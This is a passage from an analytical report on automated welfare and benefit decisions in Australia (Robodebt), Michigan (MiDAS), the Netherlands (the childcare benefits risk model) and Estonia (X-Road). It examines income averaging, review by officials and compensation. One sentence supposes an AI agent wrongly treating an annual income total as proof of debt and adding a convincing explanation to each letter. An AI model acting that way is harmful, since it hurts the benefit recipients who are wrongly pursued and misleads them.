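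Take a woman who earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Under simplified rules, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. The software therefore calculates that in each fortnight on benefit she received

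0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450

too much. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt is A$5,850. A 10 percent penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, brings the bill to A$6,435.

People who owe very different amounts can receive the same bill. Each person in this table spends 13 fortnights on benefit and earns A$26,000 over the year:

| Pay per fortnight while on benefit | Pay per fortnight afterwards | True debt | Debt from averaging |
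|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| **A$200, not declared** | A$1,800 | A$650 | A$5,850 |
| **A$1,000, not declared** | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The annual total is not enough to tell these people apart, though a single call to the employer or a start date for the job would be. With a start date, the software would have spread the first woman's pay over the correct 13 fortnights, but employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year.

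Officers had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, usually when the recipient agreed that their pay had been regular. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that this was legitimate where other evidence supported the result. Robodebt used the same arithmetic without the other evidence. In 2014 Human Services had compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent of the averaged debts were different. Some of them may have been too low rather than too high.

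Recipients who cooperated could also receive an averaged debt. Human Services sent them a letter asking them to confirm their employer and earnings, and many did so because the annual figure was right. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread that figure across the year. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

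The department said about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics described the other 20 percent as an error rate. But the 80 percent included people who had moved house, never saw the letter and were given debts calculated from averaged income, so the share of wrong debts could have been much higher than 20 percent.

### Warnings before and during the scheme

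The earlier calculation covered the chance that anyone would notice a faulty rule. With Robodebt, people noticed before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser at the department warned that the debts might also be wrong.

Human Services responded by changing how it described the plan. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March said that legislation was unnecessary. The proposal didn't mention averaging, and it said that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. The committee approved it on 25 March.

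In May and June 2015, the department tested the process on about 2,600 people. Around 60 percent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. If the response rate were the same at full scale, most cases would end with an averaged debt. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a senior manager stopped it.

Compliance officers could see the consequences in individual files. One of them, Colleen Taylor, worried that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, then went to more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns.

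Another employee told a journalist that managers had stopped officers from correcting errors. According to a summary of the employee's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The minister's office called the claims incorrect, but the department was introducing a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as a sign that some of the claims were right.

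On 8 March 2017, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. Terry Carney, the legal scholar who later published the argument about the burden of proof, decided the case. He told Human Services to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. A department lawyer found no grounds for an appeal. The department accepted the ruling in that case but kept averaging other people's income.

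Appeals to the tribunal failed as a formal check because the department treated each one as an isolated case. The tribunal did not publish its decisions in these appeals, so other recipients could not cite them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment that the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed them to a court.

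The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with the false claim that Human Services had since adjusted the plan. It also supplied new in-house advice that allowed averaging as a last resort. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the system was lawful, and for the next two years both departments cited the Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt.

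Averaging ended only after two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first recipient's debt within five days of her application, but had been unwilling to do the same for everyone else. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion that led the government to stop averaging. The minister, Stuart Robert, announced on 19 November that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The whole scheme closed on 30 June 2020, five years after staff began running a manual version and almost four after the online system's first limited release.

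### People, money and misconduct

Counts of Robodebt's victims differ because they cover different groups. The Royal Commission reported that the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, but this count includes only people who had paid something. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which probably includes people who received a demand but had not paid. The New Daily (2023) mentions almost 200,000 people who by October 2022 had spent years fighting debts they did not owe. The original figure of 866,857 is a count of mismatches, so one person could appear in it several times.

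The Australian government wrote off Robodebt debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, and class members received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. The New Daily values that settlement at A$1.2 billion, while iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* gives A$1.8 billion. The higher figure is close to the total written off, and the lower one probably leaves out some of the cancelled debts.

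After an appeal, the Federal Court approved another settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people had registered, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so compensation would average A$3,800 per person. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments are not due to start until mid-2028. The government has promised to exempt the money from tax and from income tests for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

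AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts, the 2022 compensation and the new settlement add up to A$2.41 billion, which suggests that the A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts already includes the refunds.

Much of that sum is money the government had no right to, so comparing the policy's savings with its running costs is a better way to measure it. The government had budgeted to save A$4.772 billion up to 2021–22. The Royal Commission estimated that the policy actually saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The 2026 settlement would roughly double that loss.

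The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which began investigating in April 2025. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

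It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the plan. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they made to the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, all the investigations the Royal Commission recommended in its sealed chapter are now complete.

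### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing its new software, MiDAS, with private contractors in 2011. The aim was for the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to a federal appeal ruling summarised in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The project replaced the agency's platform, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it a "system rewrite". But the agency still applied much of the same unemployment law, so MiDAS is not a perfect example of greenfield design.

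From October 2013, the software could accuse someone of fraud without an official ever opening the file:

1. MiDAS compared claims with other records, including the wages that employers reported.
2. If a claimant had wages in a quarter when they also claimed benefits, MiDAS spread those wages evenly over every week of the quarter.
3. If the result conflicted with the claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
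4. If the claimant didn't reply, or chose certain answers, it recorded a finding of fraud.
5. The agency stopped any current benefits, demanded repayment with a penalty, and could take money from wages and tax refunds.

vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* contains the court's description of the formula, known as income spreading. It is Robodebt's averaging over a shorter period. Suppose a worker earns US$1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and correctly claims US$300 a week for the remaining seven. Spreading US$6,000 over 13 weeks gives about US$462 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden wages in all seven weeks of the claim.

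Michigan's penalty was four times the overpayment. If the agency disallowed all seven weeks, this worker would owe US$2,100 in repayment and a US$8,400 penalty, or US$10,500 in total. Robodebt's 10 percent penalty would have added US$210. Michigan also accused people of dishonesty, which a mismatch in wages cannot show. Its questionnaire did not give the reason the software had flagged the claim, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), so even someone who answered might not know which weeks or employer to explain.

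Some claimants never received the questionnaire. According to the district court, Hyon Pak lost federal tax refunds for three years over false fraud findings, without notice or a chance to present evidence.

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) quotes the agency's description of the new process, in which trained staff investigate each case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. Australian officers did much the same work before Robodebt.

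### Michigan's reviews and the courts

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. In 2016 the state reviewed more than 20,000 that the software had decided alone and found 93 percent were wrong.

A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on the first 14,454. The agency upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. It gave these reasons for the reversals:

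| Reason | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| **The agency had averaged wages over a quarter** | 72% |
| **The agency reached the claimant and learned something new** | 15% |
| **Information had arrived after the decision** | 7.5% |
| **There had been no overpayment** | 5% |
| **The hearings office had sent the case back** | 0.5% |

Some claimants whose cases were reversed may have hidden wages, but the agency had punished them for fraud without evidence that could prove it. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging as a way to show that someone worked in a particular week, so the agency reversed cases that relied on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do.

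If the 47.5 percent rate held for all 28,000 cases, the agency would have reversed about 13,000 of them. It also reversed at least 18,600 cases that software had decided alone, which would bring the total to about 32,000 unsupported findings. This estimate is consistent with a press report in the AI Incident Database that the state had acknowledged wrongly accusing at least 20,000 people and possibly 40,000.

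Two groups of lawsuits followed. In the federal case, Cahoo, claimants sued officials and contractors for depriving them of due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. An appeal court let the claims continue in 2019. In June 2023 a divided panel of the same court harshly criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

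*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a judge approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in the state case, Bauserman, in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped. That averages about US$6,700 each, but the group is a small fraction of the people MiDAS accused.

### The design, the officer and the rule

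Robodebt modified an existing process and Michigan's system replaced one, but both treated averaged wages as evidence and a failure to respond as guilt, so this difference does not explain the harm well. It may explain how the mistake was introduced. Robodebt's designers could present averaging as a long-standing practice because officers had sometimes used it, which made a major change look like a faster version of the old process. Continuity with an existing process, which defenders of retrofitting see as an advantage, helped hide the change in this case. In Michigan, the agency set out to automate as many decisions as possible, and its designers included accusations of fraud, which depend on what a person knew and intended.

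The removal of the officer explains more. The Royal Commission called the loss of the human element a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. An officer who obtained weekly or fortnightly pay records would have cleared the people in both examples. But both schemes also had versions in which staff took part, so the evidence fills all four boxes of the table from the first section:

| | Staff took some part | Software handled routine cases alone |
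|---|---|---|
| **Retrofit (Robodebt)** | Manual version from July 2015, and later versions from 2017: staff took part, but averaging continued | Online version from 2016 to early 2017: 76 percent of people received an averaged debt |
| **Closer to greenfield design (MiDAS)** | About 28,000 cases: the state reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed by May 2017 | More than 20,000 cases: the state found 93 percent wrong |

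In Michigan, the error rate was about half as high where staff had been involved. Officials may have caught many mistakes, but the software may also have sent them different kinds of cases, and some officials may have done very little with a file. Much also depended on the averaging rule. Excluding the cases it reversed because of averaging, the agency reversed about 1,900 of the remaining 9,500, or 20 percent. Staff had evidently let thousands of averaged findings through.

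In Robodebt's manual version of 2015, Australian staff handled the cases but still used averaging when a recipient didn't respond, and the Royal Commission found that this greatly increased the use of averaging. After the scandal broke, the government added a manual step before averaging, but from 2017–18 to 2019–20 the department still used averaging in 52 to 66 percent of the debts it calculated.

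Contact with people made a difference. After the changes of early 2017, about 48 percent of those who received a first letter ended up with no debt, compared with about 20 percent before. The department also changed its letters, its website and its handling of people who didn't reply, so officers alone don't explain the improvement. The increase still suggests that many of the earlier debts would have disappeared if the department had made it easier to explain a mismatch.

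The rule therefore seems to explain the unsupported findings at least as well as the officer's absence does. In both places, the agency removed the task of getting dated pay records before deciding. When it later put people back without fully restoring that task, they continued to approve unsupported findings. After staff had taken over from the software in Michigan, a lawyer for claimants told Metro Times that officials were still following many of the same abusive standards. He was suing the agency, but the Australian figures support his general point.

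Robodebt is weaker evidence for the worry that designers unknowingly discard informal checks, because Human Services knew that its officers contacted employers. The officers used legal powers to do this as an established part of the review, so it was closer to a formal check. The department dropped the task because it was slow and expensive, which fits the view that incentives decide the outcome. Michigan also had money at stake. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016.

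Robodebt probably removed some informal checks too. An officer reading a file might remember that the employer hired only for the harvest, or notice a medical certificate covering the months in question. Nobody counted how often officers prevented wrong debts this way. Neither government published an error rate for its earlier manual decisions, so it is also impossible to say how many wrong debts officers used to raise.

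The comparison is also limited because these schemes are famous for failing, so it leaves out any automated debt systems that worked well. Both governments also changed several things at once, including the number of cases, the evidence required and who had to find it. Separating these effects would require a scheme that removed the officer but used dated pay records and did not treat a failure to reply as proof.

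Better data make such a scheme possible. Australian employers now report wages each payday through Single Touch Payroll, and an interim arrangement to match these reports with benefit records began in July 2019. Software with those records would not need to spread a year's pay across 26 fortnights, and officers would not need to make most of the calls they used to make to employers. Someone would still have to handle employers' reporting errors and wages paid months after the work.

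It is also unclear how far these lessons apply to AI agents. An agent could read the file and write to the employer at little cost, so an agency would have less reason to skip these steps. But if the agent's instructions allowed it to treat an annual total as proof, it could repeat Robodebt's error and add a convincing explanation to each letter.

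## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where reviewers stayed

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed parents flagged by software, but thousands of families still ended up with debts they could not pay. Fixed rules calculated the benefit, as in Australia and Michigan, but a machine-learning risk model helped decide whose claims to check, which makes the case closer to modern AI than Robodebt was. Much of the harm came from a repayment rule older than the model and from investigations that officials ran by hand, although popular accounts often treat the model as the cause of the scandal.

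### A benefit that paid first

Childcare benefit refunds part of what working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme in 2020. Refunds range from 33.3 percent of costs for high-income families to 96 percent for low-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority's benefits service pays in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so an honest parent who gets a pay rise may have to repay some of it.

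The largest debts arose because the service treated entitlement as all or nothing. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract, or had paid her share of the costs late or only in part, the service could reclaim everything it had paid her.

Suppose childcare costs a single mother €12,000 a year and she qualifies for the highest refund. She receives €11,520 and has to pay the other €480 herself, but she runs short in December and pays only €380. A proportionate rule would refund 96 percent of the €11,900 that the nursery actually received, so she would owe €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €11,520, or 120 times as much. A high earner who made the same mistake would owe about a third of that:

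| | Low-income parent | High-income parent |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit paid in advance** | €11,520 | €4,000 |
| **Parent's own share** | €480 | €8,000 |
| **Owed for a €100 shortfall, proportionate rule** | €96 | €33 |
| **Owed for a €100 shortfall, all-or-nothing rule** | €11,520 | €4,000 |

The service might also refuse to let the mother repay in instalments. If it had labelled someone a fraudster, and that person had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, it assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. Anyone it put in this category had to repay the whole debt at once. The service used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for instalment plans faster.

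The payment process comes close to greenfield design. A June 2005 law set common rules for income-dependent benefits, including payment in advance, and the tax authority got a new service to run them. In a November 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the junior finance minister wrote that the service's software follows the legislation, with coded rules for things like income, household and hours of care. The first version of the software may have differed from the one described in 2021. The service also inherited a strict approach to fraud that had developed in Dutch social security since the 1980s.

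Paying first helps parents who could not otherwise afford the nursery, but it also makes a small mistake more serious. If the service had checked the contract before paying, a missing signature would have meant a delay, but by the time it checked, the parent had already spent the money.

The service added the risk model to a running payment process eight years after the law, so the model was a retrofit. In the table from the first section, routine payments therefore belong under greenfield design without an official, and the review of high-risk claims belongs under retrofit with an official.

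### How the model chose parents

The service used the model from April 2013 to July 2020, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*. It ran once a month, before benefits went out:

1. The payment software prepared draft decisions.
2. The model gave each application points on several dozen indicators, weighted them and added them up.
3. The software approved applications with low scores automatically.
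4. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, and the service suspended payment in the meantime.
5. The official could ask the parent for evidence, change the decision or label the parent a fraudster.

A high score did not always lead to a review. The junior minister told the Tweede Kamer in December 2021 that the service did not select applications in which nothing had changed. The service might therefore review a parent who reported a new job or different hours, but not a parent with the same score who reported no changes.

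Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the service had classed as correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. So the model predicted mistakes, which are much more common than fraud. The tax authority described the model's purpose as finding inaccuracies.

The ministry's list of inputs, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, includes the distance from home to nursery, the number of people registered at the address, how often the applicant had moved, and the number of outstanding debts. If those debts raised the score, a parent whom the service had already pursued was more likely to be picked again. Amnesty International describes the model as able to change itself without a programmer. The list of inputs varied from year to year, which could mean that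 staff refitted the model periodically.

When a model learns from past checks, differences in how often an agency checked each group can look like differences in how often those groups make mistakes. Suppose two groups each send in 10,000 applications, 5 percent of which contain a mistake. If officials check 4,000 applications from the first group and 1,000 from the second, they will find about 200 mistakes in the first and 50 in the second. A model that treats the unchecked applications as correct will estimate that the first group makes four times as many mistakes. How much this affected the Dutch model depends on how its developers chose their training examples.

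### Nationality and income

One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received a higher score. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. It was also unnecessary, because the service had less intrusive options, as the government acknowledged in the November 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer. The government nevertheless told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence is weak, because the input separated applicants by whether they held Dutch nationality.

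Accounts are less consistent on whether the model used dual nationality. If it used only a yes-or-no entry for Dutch citizenship, a parent with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality would have counted as Dutch. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax authority said it had not used dual-nationality data in the model since October 2018, which implies that it had done so before. The tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014. It still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

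Low income raised the score too, at least from March 2016. In an April 2022 letter, the government told the Tweede Kamer that the model had most often selected people who were single, had low incomes or were not Dutch. In figures sent with the letter, selected families had an average income of €20,956, against €70,426 in the comparison group, and 23 percent of selected applicants had a partner, against 86 percent.

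The same analysis found that no single indicator could put someone in the highest-risk group. Parents the model selected would probably still have been selected if they had scored differently on one indicator. Removing nationality would therefore have spared few of them, although it would have ended an unlawful practice. Other inputs could also stand in for nationality. According to a research report sent to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), an indicator based on age and citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect. This may be because immigrants usually get that number later in life than people born in the Netherlands.

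### Why the review did not protect parents

Officials who reviewed an application did not know why it had a high score. That alone does not explain the failure, because Allegheny County's hotline staff did not get an explanation either. But the hotline staff had their own information, while Dutch reviewers mostly had to rely on documents from the parent.

Parents struggled to supply the right documents. When they asked what was wrong or missing, the service often did not answer. A mother who had forgotten to sign a contract might send months of bank statements without ever learning that her signature was missing.

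Suspending payment before reviewing the case made this worse. The mother in the earlier example normally pays €40 a month herself, but during the review she has to pay the full €1,000. If she falls behind with the nursery, she has broken the rule about paying her share, so a review of a parent who had done nothing wrong could create the violation that justified it.

Even a careful reviewer could do great harm. An official who noticed the mother's missing €100 had found a real mistake, but under the all-or-nothing rule the mother then owed €11,520. Any measure of how accurately officials detected mistakes would have counted this as a success. The failure therefore need not have involved automation bias, because the official's judgment about the missing €100 could be consistent with both the model's output and the rule.

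The service also had a financial reason to prefer large repayments, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. If an official costs €80,000 a year, covering that cost takes seven repayments of €11,520 or more than 800 repayments of €96.

Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however small the mistake, but the policy left them almost no room to consider a family's circumstances. They also saw few applications with low risk scores, so they had little chance to notice that better-off parents forgot signatures too.

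### Harm that did not come from the model

The scandal began years before the service introduced the model in 2013. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the wrongful stops and repayment demands from 2004 to 2019.

Officials also investigated whole groups without needing a score. When they suspected fraud by some people from one country, they searched the database for everyone with that nationality. One alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led them to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, at least 97 percent of whom had not been part of the alert. In another case, the service stopped benefits for families who had used the same childminding agency. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

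These group investigations followed a change in the political mood. In 2013 the press reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to claim housing and healthcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that journalists and politicians had exaggerated the problem, and that the uproar had pushed the tax authority to treat non-Dutch claimants more aggressively.

For years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the repayment rule, even after its consequences had become known. It did not rule until October 2019 that the service could reduce a repayment to fit the circumstances. The law had not changed, so the service could probably have done this all along. The court apologised to parents in 2021. Dutch parents who appealed had faced judges who agreed with the service, unlike in Australia, where the tribunal had found the fault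 in averaging and the department ignored it.

| Harm | Who or what decided | Part played by the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspended payments and demands for evidence after a high score** | The model chose the application and an official reviewed it | Central |
| **Investigations of everyone in a suspected group** | Officials | Not needed |
| **Refusal of instalment plans** | A fixed threshold | None |
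| **Repayment of the whole benefit** | The service's reading of the law | Affected who had to repay, but not how much |
| **Unsuccessful appeals** | The Council of State | None |

The tax authority also kept a separate fraud blacklist, which covered more than childcare benefit. Staff used it to record suspicions, often with incorrect data, and the authority had no legal basis for it, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. Some parents were on the blacklist, but that was not the same as having a high score.

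The data protection authority imposed two fines. The first, decided on 25 November 2021, was for the benefits service's handling of nationality (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). It was €2.75 million and covered both the records of second nationalities and their use in deciding whom to investigate (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). The second, for the blacklist, was €3.7 million (DutchNews, 2022). The money returned to the general budget that pays for the tax authority, so the fines gave it little financial reason to change.

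### How the investigators differ

Investigators disagree more about which part of the scandal matters most than about the facts. A parliamentary committee examined the childcare benefit in 2020 and called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice. Its report led to the cabinet's resignation in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, chaired by Michiel van Nispen, examined fraud policy more broadly and reported in 2024. It blamed the cabinet, parliament, government services, the courts and the press. The data protection authority considered only how the tax authority had used personal data.

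Amnesty International focused on the risk model but did not argue that it had caused all the harm, calling it a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. Its remedies include a ban on self-learning algorithms for public decisions with legal effect. Van Nispen's committee wanted more human contact between officials and the public, wider access to legal aid, and a budget of €100 million for the data protection authority.

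Banning algorithms or adding more human contact would not have changed the mother's debt of €11,520 while the repayment rule was in force. Legal aid might have helped more, because a well-argued case could have persuaded the court sooner.

### What happened to the warnings

People inside and outside the service noticed that something was wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, told managers in a memo that the service had treated the childminding agency's clients wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in the same investigation.

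Four public bodies had warned more broadly in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and that this would lead to stress and illness. The politicians in charge still took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem.

The benefits service's managers did not adopt a data protection assessment of the model until March 2021, eight months after they had stopped using it.

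Palmen's memo supports part of the case for keeping people in a process, because a lawyer who saw the files recognised the injustice and reported it. But her memo reached managers and changed nothing, as happened with Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt.

### The families and their compensation in 2026

The cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and at first expected several thousand. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). About 60 percent of them received the minimum of €30,000 after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, roughly a thousand times the two fines combined. Basic compensation to parents made up €1.7 billion of that.

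By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for further damages, and the government had settled 3,300 of these claims. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were also open. Courts had imposed 17,937 deadlines on the compensation office for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them, or 79 percent.

The process sped up during 2026, but perhaps not enough. According to a government progress letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), nearly all the initial assessments were complete and a new route for further damages was under way. Palmen, now the junior minister responsible for compensation, warned in September that the government might still miss its end-of-2027 target. A foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van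 Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The bill may grow further because of harm to children. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, although that number does not show how many would have been removed anyway. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

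The government may also have compensated many people who were not victims. The newspaper NRC put their number at 20,000 or more, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The government had assumed bias wherever the service seemed to have stopped a benefit without first sending a letter. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. Government auditors later confirmed that the letter records existed and were accurate, but ministers had blocked the use of those records. The ministry replied that nobody could tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

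If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. The other figures are inconclusive. The compensation office rejected 14,805 parents after a quick first test but recognised them after a full assessment. Either the quick test missed a third of all victims, or the full assessment was too generous, or both.

### Whether keeping people helped

The Dutch case is strong evidence that having a person in the process is not enough protection. Officials already reviewed the high-risk applications, ran the group investigations and heard the objections, so a law that required only human involvement would have changed very little.

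The scandal is weaker evidence against the more careful claim that officials protect people when they have time, independent information and the authority to act. The Dutch reviewers had little information of their own and almost no authority to be lenient, so the case cannot show how much reviewers with all three would have helped.

The Dutch case also differs from Robodebt and Michigan, where officials mostly failed to stop a faulty calculation. Dutch officials added to the harm by choosing whole nationalities to investigate. Supporters of greenfield design can fairly point out that software with a proportionate rule would have reclaimed €96 from the mother and left everyone else of her nationality alone. The software would need to know what the nursery had received, and nurseries could report that directly.

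The third view, that law and incentives matter most, fits the repayment rule best. The court's October 2019 decision let officials reduce a repayment without new software or staff. But it would not have fixed how families were selected, which depended on the model's inputs and on officials' suspicions. Replacing the model with a random sample would have spread reviews evenly across rich and poor parents. Under the old rule, more high earners would then have received demands for €4,000 over a missing signature, and they might have had the money and lawyers to challenge the rule earlier.

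## Estonia, where decisions run on shared digital registers

Much of Estonia's administration runs on data that agencies read directly from one another's databases, and software issues many decisions with no official involved. If Dutch nurseries had similarly reported payments straight to the benefits service, parents would have had far less to prove. No failure on the scale of Robodebt has come to light in Estonia, which makes it the most encouraging case for people who want to build government around automation. But the evidence comes mostly from court rulings and legal commentary, and we can't tell from these how often the software is wrong.

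### New registers under older laws

After regaining independence in 1991, Estonia built the parts of its digital state that all agencies share more or less from nothing. *Estonia* (Nyman-Metcalf, 2026) traces the country's e-government to the late 1990s and early 2000s. The law on administrative procedure has recognised digital signatures since 2002, and every Estonian has a digital identity document. Public data are digital by default, so the designers of a new service can assume that the data are machine-readable.

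Many of the decisions that use these data are older than the software that now issues them. Parliament chose to add automation to the ordinary law of each field rather than pass laws about particular technologies. The Land Register Act dates from 1993 and the Commercial Pledges Act from 1996, and both now let software register an application without human involvement. In 2019, an amendment to an existing act allowed the unemployment fund to automate decisions.

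Estonia's system is therefore closer to a series of retrofits on a greenfield foundation. In the table from the first section, its unemployment benefit belongs with Dutch student grants after 1986, under retrofit with no official handling routine cases, while the shared registers belong in the greenfield row. The registers are also ageing, and Nyman-Metcalf notes that older digital services that still work well can slow the adoption of newer ones, much as working steam plants delayed electric factories.

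### One record and no second copy

X-Road connects the registers and lets one agency's software query another's database. The agency that holds the data first signs an agreement with the body that wants to use them that sets out who may have access and to how much. Officials must identify themselves with their digital ID to look something up, but most queries are automatic updates. The State Systems Authority runs the shared technology but cannot see what is in the databases.

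X-Road supports the once-only rule, under which the state may not ask people for information it already has. Estonian law also forbids agencies from keeping the same information in more than one database. A person who moves reports their new address once, and every agency entitled to use it reads the same entry.

Hammer would have approved, since Ford abolished the invoice for the same reason. Nyman-Metcalf sees it as a strength that databases cannot contradict each other. Landau's argument for duplication suggests a drawback, because organisations often discover that a record is wrong when it contradicts another.

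If a single shared register covers a million people and 1 percent of its entries are wrong, 10,000 people have a wrong entry, with no second record to check it against. If two agencies kept separate records with the same error rate, and their mistakes were independent, the records would disagree for about 19,800 people. Only about 100 people would have a wrong entry in both. Duplication would expose nearly every error, but someone would have to resolve about 19,800 mismatches, roughly as many as Australian officers reviewed in a year before Robodebt, which turned such mismatches into debts. The once-only rule makes that mistake harder to repeat, but wrong entries are also harder to find.

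X-Road records who used which data and when, and since 2017 people have been able to see some of these records for their own data through a data tracker on the state portal. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that agencies join voluntarily and that the tracker covers 22 databases. In November 2026 the government approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the security service. The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

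The tracker works well for catching officials who snoop, but it does little to catch wrong decisions because it shows that an agency read an entry without showing whether the entry was correct. A claimant can see that the unemployment fund has read her job record, but she still has to open the record and check it herself to find a wrong date.

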